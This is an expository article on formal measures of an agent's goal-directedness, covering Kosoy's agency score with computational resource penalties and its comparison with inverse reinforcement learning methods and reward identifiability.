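Something with a short description can still take a great deal of computation to produce. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the example of a chess endgame table, which records whether each position with a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. Its complexity is low because the rules of chess determine every entry, but filling it in takes an enormous amount of computation. Sunehag calls the least computational work needed to produce something from a near-shortest description its depth. ADAM accounts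 for a policy's complexity but not its depth.

Kosoy regards the unbounded ADAM as a toy model for this reason, and pointed the commenter to a measure from 2020 that could replace K.

### Five resources

The 2020 measure, C, treats a policy as a machine with a finite memory. A program P runs once and writes out a circuit R. At every step, R takes the latest observation and the state of the memory, then produces an action and a new state. In a trained neural network, P would correspond to the training and R to the network in use. C charges for five things:

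- description length, the number of bits in P
- running time, the number of gates in R
- running space, which is the depth of R (its longest chain of gates) or the number of bits of memory, whichever is larger
- preparation time, the number of steps P takes to write R
- preparation space, the memory P uses while doing so

C adds these up with a price on each, after taking the logarithm of the two times:

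C = length + p₁ log₂(running time) + p₂ (running space) + p₃ log₂(preparation time) + p₄ (preparation space).

Description length has a price of 1, and any other price may be zero. An object's cost is the lowest total cost of any program that produces it.

Kosoy takes logarithms so that searching for n bits counts about as much as storing them. Sunehag illustrates why this is fair with a procedure that tries candidates in order until it finds the one n-bit string that a test accepts. Each bit of the answer supplied in advance halves the number of candidates. For a 60-bit string, a program could store all 60 bits and search nothing, store 40 and test about a million candidates, or store none and test 2⁶⁰. If each doubling of the search counts as one bit, all three options total 60 bits. The space terms need no logarithm because a machine with s bits of memory can pass through 2ˢ states before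 it repeats itself, so s is already on the same scale as the logarithm of time.

Leonid Levin combined length and time in a similar way in 1984. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts his measure, called Kt, with the older method of fixing a time limit and finding the shortest program that meets it. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so it needs no time limit. If the price of preparation time is one bit per doubling and the other three prices are zero, C is the lowest Kt complexity of any circuit for the policy.

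### The bounded score

The same penalties apply to utility functions. Each one is a small machine that updates a record after every action and observation and computes a reward from that record. A goal such as keeping a promise might need only one bit of memory, to track whether a promise is outstanding. One reader thought C(U) in the definition was a misprint of K(U), but Kosoy meant C, so a goal that is slow to evaluate is penalized more than one that is quick.

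Environments have finite memory too. The simplicity prior, ζ₀, gives each program that outputs an environment a weight of 2^(−C). C is higher for environments that take more computing power to simulate, so the prior makes them less likely.

A policy π then has a score of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least π's expected utility satisfies

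C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

D is the divergence of ζ from the simplicity prior, ζ₀. Kosoy writes both priors as mixtures of the same environments and averages log₂ of the ratio of each environment's share in ζ₀ to its share in ζ, weighted by ζ₀'s shares. D is the smallest such average over all ways of writing the mixtures. It is infinite if ζ rules out something ζ₀ allows.

Kosoy included D to stop anyone from hiding the policy in the prior, but it seems too weak for that. Take the relay that clicks at random a million times, with warmth as its goal. Let ζ give weight 1/11 to ζ₀ and 10/11 to a copy of ζ₀ in which any departure from the relay's clicks makes every later reading cold. Departing is then worth at most 1/11. If the relay can expect warm readings more than 1/11 of the time, its policy is the only optimal one, and any equally good policy has to reproduce all its clicks. The divergence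 is at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, so the relay still scores nearly a million bits with warmth as its goal. The bounded score needs ADAM's penalty for describing the prior, measured in C.

### A puzzle that is easy to check

Suppose a machine receives a random 50-bit number every morning and must reply at once with a 50-bit string that a fixed scrambling rule turns into that number. Anyone can run the rule forwards in about 2¹⁰ (1,000) steps. Assume that the fastest way to run it backwards is to try all 2⁵⁰ strings, which takes 2⁶⁰ steps. The observer knows that the numbers are random, so working out the prior takes no computation.

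Suppose each doubling of preparation time adds one bit to C, and the other three resources add nothing. A solver can't avoid these bits by moving its work into the circuit, because P needs preparation time to write out every gate. If the program for U is 100 bits long and its preparation time adds 10, C(U) is 110. The solver's program needs the scrambling rule plus about 10 bits for the search, or 110 bits in total, and its preparation time adds 60. Its C is therefore 170, for a net score of 60 bits. Measured by K alone, the solver would net at most 110 − 100 = 10 bits, which reflect only the code for the search loop.

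A shortcut would lower every solver's score. If five more bits of program made the search 2²⁰ times faster, the lowest total for any solver would be 115 + 40 = 155, and the net score would drop to 45. This would also be the score of a machine still trying all 2⁵⁰ strings, because the score depends on the lowest total among policies that do as well.

A solver that tries only a thousandth of the strings solves about one puzzle in a thousand, but its net score is still about 50 bits. As before, the score reflects how hard the result is to match and is a poor measure of how much utility the agent gets.

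### Computable, but out of reach

No program can compute K or AIXI's prior. Penalizing preparation time removes both obstacles. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (Baez and Stay, 2010) studies the total weight of all programs that halt, with one penalty for length and another for the logarithm of running time. Without the running-time penalty, the total is Chaitin's number, the probability that a random program halts, which is uncomputable. Any positive penalty on running time makes the total computable.

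At one bit per doubling of running time, a program that halts after t steps has its weight divided by t. If an observer runs every program for a million steps, the programs still running can add at most a millionth to the total, because the weights before this division add up to at most 1. An observer who wants more precision can run the programs for longer.

The same penalty makes the search for policies with lower totals finite. To find out whether any policy has a total below 170 bits, an observer runs every program shorter than 170 bits and stops each one when the penalty for its running time uses up the remaining bits. If neither the time nor the memory used in preparation counted, a program could run forever before writing its circuit, and the observer would again have no way to tell whether to keep waiting. No program can always confirm that two policies have exactly equal expected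 utility, but allowing a small margin of error solves this remaining problem.

Checking every program shorter than 170 bits is a finite task, but it is infeasible because it takes about 170 × 2¹⁷⁰ steps, or more than 10⁵³. Kosoy listed as open problems how hard it is to evaluate the score, given either the policy's code or only the ability to query the policy, and how hard it is to produce a policy with a given score.

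C may also not be the right measure. Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that ADAM inherits AIXI's problems, and that its complexity measure should eventually come from what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior. Such a prior would be broad enough to describe realistic worlds, yet a feasible algorithm could learn and plan well under it. Kosoy doubts that limiting the resources of arbitrary programs will produce one, since this typically leads to agents that are computable but still far too slow to be practical. Nobody has one yet, although Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning already works as if it did.

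### Proving that no cheaper policy exists

The puzzle's 60 bits depended on the assumption that no method beats trying every string. Sunehag notes that one successful run puts an upper limit on the work a task takes, but establishing a lower limit means covering every possible program. An observer who finds a solver that needs little computation therefore has an upper limit on the score, but only a proof that no solver needs less would give a lower limit.

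Computer scientists have very few such proofs. Nobody has even proved that P differs from NP, so every puzzle whose answers can be checked quickly might also have a fast solver. If they all do, the cost of solving one, at one bit per doubling, would grow only with the logarithm of its size.

Researchers rely on conjectures when they lack proofs. In *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture*, Abboud, Williams and Yu (2018) note that most lower bounds on running time for problems with fairly fast algorithms assume one of three hypotheses, each supported only by circumstantial evidence. The hypotheses concern how hard it is to find three numbers that add up to zero, to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points, and to satisfy many logical conditions at once (the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis).

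All three were refuted in October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed the refutations together on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The hypothesis about logical conditions shows how a refutation changes a score. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the problem 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Under that hypothesis, a machine that solves 3SAT would have scored a number of bits proportional to n. Then an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) (Aaronson, 2026). The score now grows more slowly than n, though only slightly, since √log n is still below 4 for a million variables.

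In practice an observer would have to judge a goal's difficulty by the best known method of achieving it. Cryptographers do the same when they say that a cipher offers 128 bits of security, which usually means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. This is a reasonable working rule, but it can distort comparisons between goals. A goal with an undiscovered shortcut seems harder to achieve than it is, so the observer may choose it over the agent's real one.

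### How much can a small machine score?

Simple controllers are a natural test case because their complexity and preparation time are easy to bound. As we saw, a controller with n internal states has a complexity of at most about n log n bits, or 22,000 bits for the heater controller with 1,000 states. Counting preparation time raises this bound by only about 15 bits, since writing out a circuit for the controller's table takes perhaps a few tens of thousands of steps.

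We don't yet know whether any machine comes close to the ceiling for the unbounded score. Kosoy asked in particular whether, for infinitely many n, there is an n-state machine whose score is at least proportional to n. The commenter's short program, which tries every table and copies the best, can't rule this out because it fails under AIXI's uncomputable prior.

Under a computable prior that program would work, but the prior also penalizes the computation used in its search. There are about 2²²⁰⁰⁰ tables to try. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of computation, trying them all adds as many bits as storing the right one, even before counting the work of testing each. At half a bit per doubling, the penalty for the search could be as low as 11,000 bits, and then no 1,000-state controller could have much more than 11,000 bits of net agency. How much agency a small machine can have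 therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty for computing.

### Raising the prices

Kosoy expects that raising prices can lower a score by at most a constant. The puzzle solver's score goes up, provided that trying every string remains the cheapest method:

| Price per doubling | C(U) | Cheapest solver | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| ½ | 105 | 140 | 35 |
| 1 | 110 | 170 | 60 |
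| 2 | 120 | 230 | 110 |

A short argument supports Kosoy's expectation. Raising prices never lowers a policy's cost, so every rival that does as well still costs at least as much as before. The score can fall only because of the terms on the other side of the inequality. One of these, C(U), rises by a fixed amount. When the price goes from 0 to 1, that amount is 10 bits for the puzzle, and it would be 40 bits for a goal that takes 2⁴⁰ steps to evaluate. The simplicity prior also changes, since it now penalizes slow worlds more heavily, but the old prior's divergence from the new one is at most a constant. The most the score can fall therefore depends on the goal and the prices, and is the same for every policy.

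Kosoy gives a policy an infinite score, and calls it perfectly goal-directed, when no finite machine can match its expected utility. Kosoy thought that a policy with this property at a low price of computing would keep it at higher prices, since an infinite score minus a fixed loss is still infinite. A policy that is perfect when computing is free would then be perfect at any price. This fits the intuition that someone who is brilliant compared with people who have powerful computers is also brilliant compared with people who don't.

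Kosoy used this to rank policies another way, by the lowest price at which they become perfectly goal-directed. If only one resource has a price, this gives each policy a single number. Kosoy also noticed that a prior with weights of 2 to the minus C has the same form as the distribution of energies among the molecules of a gas, with prices in place of quantities such as temperature and pressure. Baez and Stay had developed that analogy in detail, treating the logarithm of running time as energy and program length as volume, so that a price of zero on computing corresponds to infinite temperature. Kosoy speculated that a policy's lowest price might mark something like a phase transition, as when a liquid freezes.

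## How does the method differ from inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also aims to infer an agent's goal from its behavior, and its algorithms already work on real data, such as taxi drivers' routes. They can do this because they assume more about the agent and its environment than Kosoy does. Most of them treat the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The greenhouse, with its states "cold" and "warm", is an example.

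### Linear conditions and a margin

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent acts optimally. Their reward function R is a list with one number for each state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, with one row per state, and let Pₐ be the same table when it takes some other action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a and in every state,

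(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ compares where the policy's action leads with where a leads. The condition therefore means that the agent can't gain by departing from its policy once, in any state.

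For the controller that always heats, the condition reduces to 0.7 × (R_warm − R_cold) ≥ 0, because heating raises the chance of a warm reading from 0.2 to 0.9. Any reward function in which R_warm is at least R_cold satisfies this condition, including one that is zero for both.

To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell look for one that makes the observed policy stand out. They add up, over all states, the gap between the policy's action and the next best one. They then subtract a constant λ times the total size of the rewards, and cap each reward at some maximum. All of this is linear programming, which computers do efficiently. With a cap of 1, the greenhouse gives

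1.4 × (R_warm − R_cold) − λ × (|R_warm| + |R_cold|).

If λ is below 1.4, the best choice is 1 for warm and −1 for cold. If λ is above 1.4, the best choice is 0 for both, and the controller seems to have no preference. The observer can't determine which λ to use from the controller's behavior.

Assuming optimality can also hide an agent's preferences. Heating helps equally in both states, so an agent that strictly prefers warmth should heat in both. The controller makes a single systematic mistake, which is to heat only after cold readings. The only rewards that then satisfy the conditions rate cold and warm equally, so the controller looks indifferent between them.

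### A prior over rewards and a tolerance for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes. They start with a prior probability for each reward function and update it by Bayes' theorem after every observed action. This requires a model of how likely an agent with reward R is to take action a in state s, and they use

Pr[a | s, R] = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

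where the sum runs over all available actions. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that fits this formula is Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution for the energies of molecules has the same form. The constant β expresses how much the observer trusts the agent's skill. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality.

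Suppose γ is ½ and warmth is worth 1. Heating then has a Q-value 0.35 higher than idling. At β = 10, a controller that wants warmth heats 97% of the time, and one that wants cold heats 3% of the time. Each hour of heating multiplies the odds of "warmth" against "cold" by about 33. An occasional idle hour lowers those odds but doesn't rule out warmth.

Ng and Russell's method is a special case of Bayesian inference. When the observer knows the whole policy and it is optimal, their linear program returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favors rewards close to zero. The λ penalty plays the same role as 2^(−K(U)) in Kosoy's method, but it measures simplicity by the total size of the rewards instead of the length of their description. For example, a reward of 1 in each of a thousand states has a total size of 1,000, although a few bits describe it.

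Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. The agents were imperfect, either learners stopped before they had finished learning or planners that looked slightly too few steps ahead. Their method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did, and the policies computed from those rewards also did better.

### Matching averages

A third approach starts from features, which are quantities the observer can count, such as miles of interstate or left turns. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A learner whose average feature counts match the agent's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of behavior can produce the same averages.

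Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond the observed averages. In an environment without chance, it has the form

Pr[path] = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) lists the feature counts along the path, θ lists the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights that match the observed averages are also the ones that make the observed paths most probable.

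The maximum-entropy formula compares whole paths, while Ramachandran and Amir's compares actions one at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Under Ramachandran and Amir's formula, the driver is equally likely to take either road at each fork, so the route that branches off alone gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under the maximum-entropy formula, each route gets a third.

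Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. The average was 77.7% for the best version of the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

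Road networks involve little randomness. For random environments, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by its probability, which makes the modeled agent too willing to gamble. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 4 or −4 with equal probability. Their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.7 and ½(e⁴ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 27.3, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 91% of the time, even though the gamble's average reward is 0.

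The causal version, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixes this. It measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The result is a pair of equations that an observer can solve step by step:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · (average of V over next states), V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

The agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls this the most popular formulation of IRL. In the example, the agent now gambles 27% of the time. Kosoy's score avoids the same error because it ranks policies by expected utility.

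### Kosoy's rule as a model of an agent

All of these methods except Ng and Russell's include a model of how an agent errs. Kosoy's rule, which weights each utility function U by 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[E(π′) ≥ E(π)], has no explicit error model, but a short derivation gives one.

The method uses the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer AI design than one that maximizes expected utility. A quantilizer ranks its options by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, using some base distribution over options. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, an agent that picks from the best tenth has at most ten times the expected cost of one that follows the base distribution, because it never makes any option more than ten times as likely as the base distribution does. *How Useful Is Quantilization for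 Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies the definition to tasks with many steps by treating whole policies as the options.

Now suppose that the agent being observed is a quantilizer with goal U, and that its base distribution is the baseline ξ.

1. If π belongs to the best fraction q, the agent follows π with probability ξ(π)/q. Otherwise the probability is zero.
2. Compared with a random draw from ξ, the goal therefore makes π more likely by a factor of 1/q, as long as π qualifies.
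3. The observer doesn't know q and picks the value that fits best. Lowering q raises the factor until π drops out. The lowest q that still includes π and every policy tied with it is Pr[E(π′) ≥ E(π)], the random-policy probability.
4. The best factor is then 1 / Pr[E(π′) ≥ E(π)], or 2 to the power of the agency score. Multiplying by the simplicity prior 2^(−K(U)) gives Kosoy's rule.

So an observer who applies the rule is fitting a model in which agents draw policies at random and accept any that clears a threshold. Someone who generates random programs and keeps the first one that performs well enough would produce such an agent after 1/q attempts on average.

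The fit inflates agency scores because it uses the best q for each utility function without a penalty. A full Bayesian calculation would average over q instead. With a uniform prior on q between 0 and 1, an agency score of 400 bits would shrink to about 8, because that prior gives almost no probability to values as small as 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. A prior that gives q = 2⁻ᵏ a weight of 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) makes extreme skill more plausible, and would reduce 400 bits only to about 384. It would still cut 6.54 bits to 2, so small scores are weaker evidence than they look.

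### A cutoff against a curve

The Boltzmann model has a counterpart for whole policies, in which the agent follows π with probability proportional to ξ(π) · exp(βE(π)). In the toy car example, if the value of a list of turns is its number of left turns and ξ is uniform, the car turns left at each junction with probability e^β/(1 + e^β). The Bayesian and maximum-entropy models agree here because no turn affects the later ones.

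For nine lefts in ten turns, the best fit is β = ln 9, where the car goes left 90% of the time. The observed list then has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 3.87%, about 40 times its probability under uniform turning, for a gain of 5.31 bits. Under the threshold model, the car draws uniformly from the 11 lists with at least nine lefts, so the observed list has probability 1/11 and the gain is 6.54 bits.

| Left turns | Gain with a threshold, in bits | Gain with the best β, in bits |
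|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 6.54 | 5.31 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 2.54 | 1.19 |

With β = ln 9, the Boltzmann car has a 35% chance of driving the perfect list, a 39% chance of driving one of the ten lists with exactly nine lefts, and a 26% chance of driving a list with eight lefts or fewer. The threshold model gives those ten lists 91%, because it gives equal probability to every policy above the cutoff and none to those below.

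For any goal and baseline, the gain with a threshold is at least as large as the gain with a Boltzmann factor. The Boltzmann factor is exp(βE(π)) divided by the average of exp(βE) under ξ. Every policy that does at least as well as π has a value of exp(βE) no smaller than exp(βE(π)), so the average is at least exp(βE(π)) times the probability that a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as π. The Boltzmann factor therefore can't exceed 1 divided by that probability. The difference may hardly matter on long records. For the car with 900 lefts in 1,000, with uniform turning as the baseline, the gain is 535 bits with a threshold and 531 with the best β.

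The methods differ more when the sizes of the rewards matter. Suppose again that ten lefts are worth 1 and any other list is worth 0.001 per left turn. The ranking is unchanged, so nine lefts still gain 6.54 bits with a threshold. With the Boltzmann model they gain less than 0.01 bits at any β, because a β large enough to favor nine lefts over eight also gives ten lefts almost all the probability. A Boltzmann-rational agent rarely makes a mistake that loses a lot of reward, so a car that makes one appears not to be pursuing the reward. The threshold model uses only the ranking, so nine lefts still count as close to the best result.

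The sharp cutoff is risky if the observer applies it to separate episodes. Suppose the car makes ten trips of ten turns, nine of them perfect and one with five lefts. If each trip is a new draw above a common threshold, the worst trip sets the threshold, and all ten trips together give only about 7 bits. A Boltzmann model gives 71 bits for the same 95 lefts. Kosoy's score treats all 100 turns as one policy and counts the lists with at least 95 lefts, which gives 74 bits, so one lapse does little damage when the cutoff applies to the agent's behavior as a whole.

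### What the observer has to know

| | Ng and Russell | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | whole policy or sampled paths | observed states and actions | sampled paths | whole policy, including situations that never arise |
| Possible goals | rewards for states or weighted features | rewards for states | weights on chosen features | all computable utility functions |
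| Environment | given | given | given | given for g₀; ADAM searches over priors |
| Model of error | none | Boltzmann | Boltzmann | threshold |

Kosoy's method requires an agent's whole policy, which is much more than its observed behavior reveals. A deterministic heater controller that gets one of two readings before each of ten hourly actions has 2 possible histories in the first hour, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth. Its policy contains 2,046 decisions, and watching it for ten hours reveals ten of them. Calculating the score requires the rest, because a policy's expected utility depends on how it would respond to readings that didn't occur. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy sets aside the question of how an AI would obtain a person's policy.

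Ramachandran and Amir close this gap by assuming that the agent responds to the same state in the same way every time. The controller then makes only two decisions, one for cold and one for warm, and the observer may see both within a few hours. This works if the assumption is true, but otherwise the observer would mistake a controller that heats on alternate hours for one that decides by tossing a coin.

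IRL also needs less data because it considers fewer goals. If 22 features describe the roads, an observer has only 22 weights to estimate. But those features cover only road type, speed, lanes and turns, so none of the weights can account for a driver who takes detours to see the river.

Restricting rewards to those that depend only on the state leaves little room for contrived goals, and Ramachandran and Amir did this partly to avoid overfitting. Kosoy's penalty for length serves the same purpose without excluding goals that nobody thought to list.

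An agent's behavior depends on its beliefs about the environment as well as its goals. Suppose an observer who knows how the boiler really works applies IRL to the controller that never heats. Ng and Russell's inequality is then reversed, so the controller must prefer cold or be indifferent. ADAM can also consider the possibility that the controller wants warmth but expects the boiler to explode.

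The methods also differ in their aims. Kosoy writes that IRL researchers usually want behavior as good as the agent's, or better only because it is less noisy, whereas Kosoy wants a helper that pursues the agent's goals significantly better than the agent does.

### What each method can compute

Planning is usually the step in IRL that takes the most computation, because testing a candidate reward requires working out how an agent with that reward would behave. Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled paths, as described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, guesses the reward's weights, finds the optimal policy for them, adjusts the weights so that the expert does better than every policy found so far, and repeats. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents most IRL algorithms as a similar two-step loop.

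Researchers have since replaced hand-picked features with neural networks. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) traces this development to Guided Cost Learning, which learns a neural cost function by the maximum-entropy principle while improving a policy from samples. The observer no longer has to list the features, but the network's design and training still influence which rewards the method finds.

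Recent work also reduces the planning. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward only at the final stage, without the loop. An agent trained on the recovered rewards had the best or nearly the best final results in most tests, which included navigating mazes and operating a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. On two harder manipulation tasks, the paper tested only whether the reward could distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

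*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines data from many agents that have different rewards but share an environment. It assumes that all the rewards are built from the same few components. An agent then doesn't have to visit every state, provided that others do, and the amount of planning grows with the number of components instead of the number of agents. The paper proves how accurately finite data recovers the rewards and how well the resulting policies do in new environments. In its experiments, those policies had lower regret than the alternatives tested.

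Statistical guarantees for IRL typically come with conditions. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies the case where the observer must estimate the transition probabilities. If some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than every alternative, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If the policy can at most tie for best, no finite number of samples guarantees a reward that works.

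Kosoy's rule has no such guarantee yet, and an observer can apply it exactly only to small problems such as the toy car. For a larger problem, the observer could estimate the score for each goal on a short list by drawing random policies from a computable baseline and simulating how well they do. Measuring a score of 20 bits would take about a million simulated policies, and a score of 50 bits about 10¹⁵. This estimate is practical only for weak agents, or for strong ones that the observer has watched for a short time.

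## Can different utility functions explain the same behavior?

Different utility functions can explain the same behavior, even when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans. Doubling every utility changes no decision, so an observer doesn't need to tell a utility function from its double. Other utility functions fit the observed behavior but predict different behavior in other situations. A greenhouse controller that always heats may want warmth or may want to burn fuel, and watching it run a different boiler can show which. Still others predict the same behavior in every situation. If an agent refuses to light a boiler, its behavior may never show whether it thinks an explosion is likely or thinks one would be terrible.

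### Potential shaping

Suppose a courier travels around a loop, from a depot to a bridge to a market and back. At each step it can move on or stay. It earns 8 for arriving at the market and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is ½.

We can give each place s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place) to the reward for every step leaves the best policies unchanged. Suppose the bridge has a potential of 4 and the other two places have a potential of 0.

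| Step | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay on the bridge | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Bridge to market | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Any other step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A direct trip from the depot to the market is worth 4 under both sets of rewards (½ × 8 under the old and 2 + ½ × 4 under the new), even though the new rewards make it look as if the courier likes reaching the bridge. If the courier pauses on the bridge for one step, the trip is worth 2 under both.

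This works because a courier gains a place's potential by arriving and loses it by leaving. Over a whole route, the additions cancel except for −Φ(starting place), which is the same for every policy. Without discounting, the additions must sum to zero around any cycle, so an agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles (Brown University course slides, 2024). Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

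Potential shaping is harmless for Kosoy's method because, for a courier that starts at the depot, the old and new rewards add up to the same utility function. It causes problems when the observer writes the reward as a function of only the current state and action, as is common in IRL. The observer then has to average Φ over the possible next states, so the reward depends on one environment's transition probabilities.

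### Fuel or warmth?

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. They study the maximum-causal-entropy agent from the last section, which chooses better actions exponentially more often. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function makes π the agent's policy and v its value function, meaning the total the agent expects from each state onward:

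R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − γ · (average of v over next states) + v(s).

The observer sees the policy π but not v, so any choice of v is consistent with the observed behavior. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n degrees of freedom remain.

Suppose a controller heats 80% of the time regardless of the reading, and γ is ½. If v is zero everywhere, heating is worth 1.39 more than idling in both states, so the controller prefers burning fuel. If v is 3.96 higher for warm than for cold, the reward doesn't depend on the action, and each warm hour is worth 3.96 more than a cold one. Both explanations fit the behavior perfectly, but they predict different behavior if the controller discounts the future more steeply or gets a weaker boiler, which raises the chance of a warm reading from 0.2 to 0.55 instead of 0.9.

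| Situation | Heats, if it wants fuel | Heats, if it wants warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Original boiler, γ = ½ | 80% | 80% |
| Weaker boiler, γ = ½ | 80% | 67% |
| Original boiler, γ = ¼ | 80% | 67% |

Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant if the two differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this requires that, apart from trivial cases, no shaping in the first environment produces the same reward as a different shaping in the second. The original boiler meets this condition when paired with either of the other two situations, but those two do not meet it when paired with each other. An observer who saw only those two would see 67% both times, which a weaker taste for fuel would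 explain as well as a taste for warmth.

Barely meeting the condition is not much use either. If the second boiler raised the chance of warmth to 0.89 instead of 0.9, a controller that wants warmth would heat 79.7% of the time, and one that wants fuel would do so 80% of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of hours to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity because in practice the observer only has estimates of the policy.

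*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and to experts who share an environment and differ only in how they discount future rewards. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that observing experts in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees a reward that works in new environments, even if the reward remains partly undetermined.

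### Choosing a representative

An observer often sees an agent in only one environment, a problem economists met decades ago when they tried to infer workers' and customers' preferences from their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model and maximum-entropy IRL make identical predictions. In the economists' model, each option gets a random bonus at every step, which only the agent sees, and the agent picks the best option after the bonuses. In the IRL model, the agent values acting randomly. An observer who sees only states and actions can't tell which model is right, and so can't tell whether the agent idled for an hour at random or for a reason.

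A classical remedy in economics, from Magnac and Thesmar, is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. This gives a single answer, but the answer depends heavily on the assumption. If the observer sets the reward for idling to zero in both states, the controller above appears to value using fuel, because a reward for warmth would have to give idling in a warm greenhouse a nonzero reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a normalization only as a way to pick one representative from a set of rewards that all produce the same policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims for a representative, a least-squares reward.

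*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among the rewards consistent with the behavior by favoring reward tables that are mostly zeros or have low rank (a few patterns generate the whole table). This is similar to Kosoy's penalty for complexity. The method doesn't separate the fuel reward from the warmth reward in the greenhouse case, because each table has two nonzero entries out of four and both have rank one.

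Newer theorems show that the ambiguity extends beyond small examples. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for very general spaces of states and actions, that behavior in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for events that never happen. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's strategy. If the reward has d unknown weights and the player has fewer than d + 1 actions, a single observed response can't determine the weights. The paper's method therefore aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, rather than the exact reward.

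### Which ambiguities matter

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a precise test, which groups together all the rewards that would have produced the same data. The data suffice for a purpose if all the rewards within each group give the same result for that purpose.

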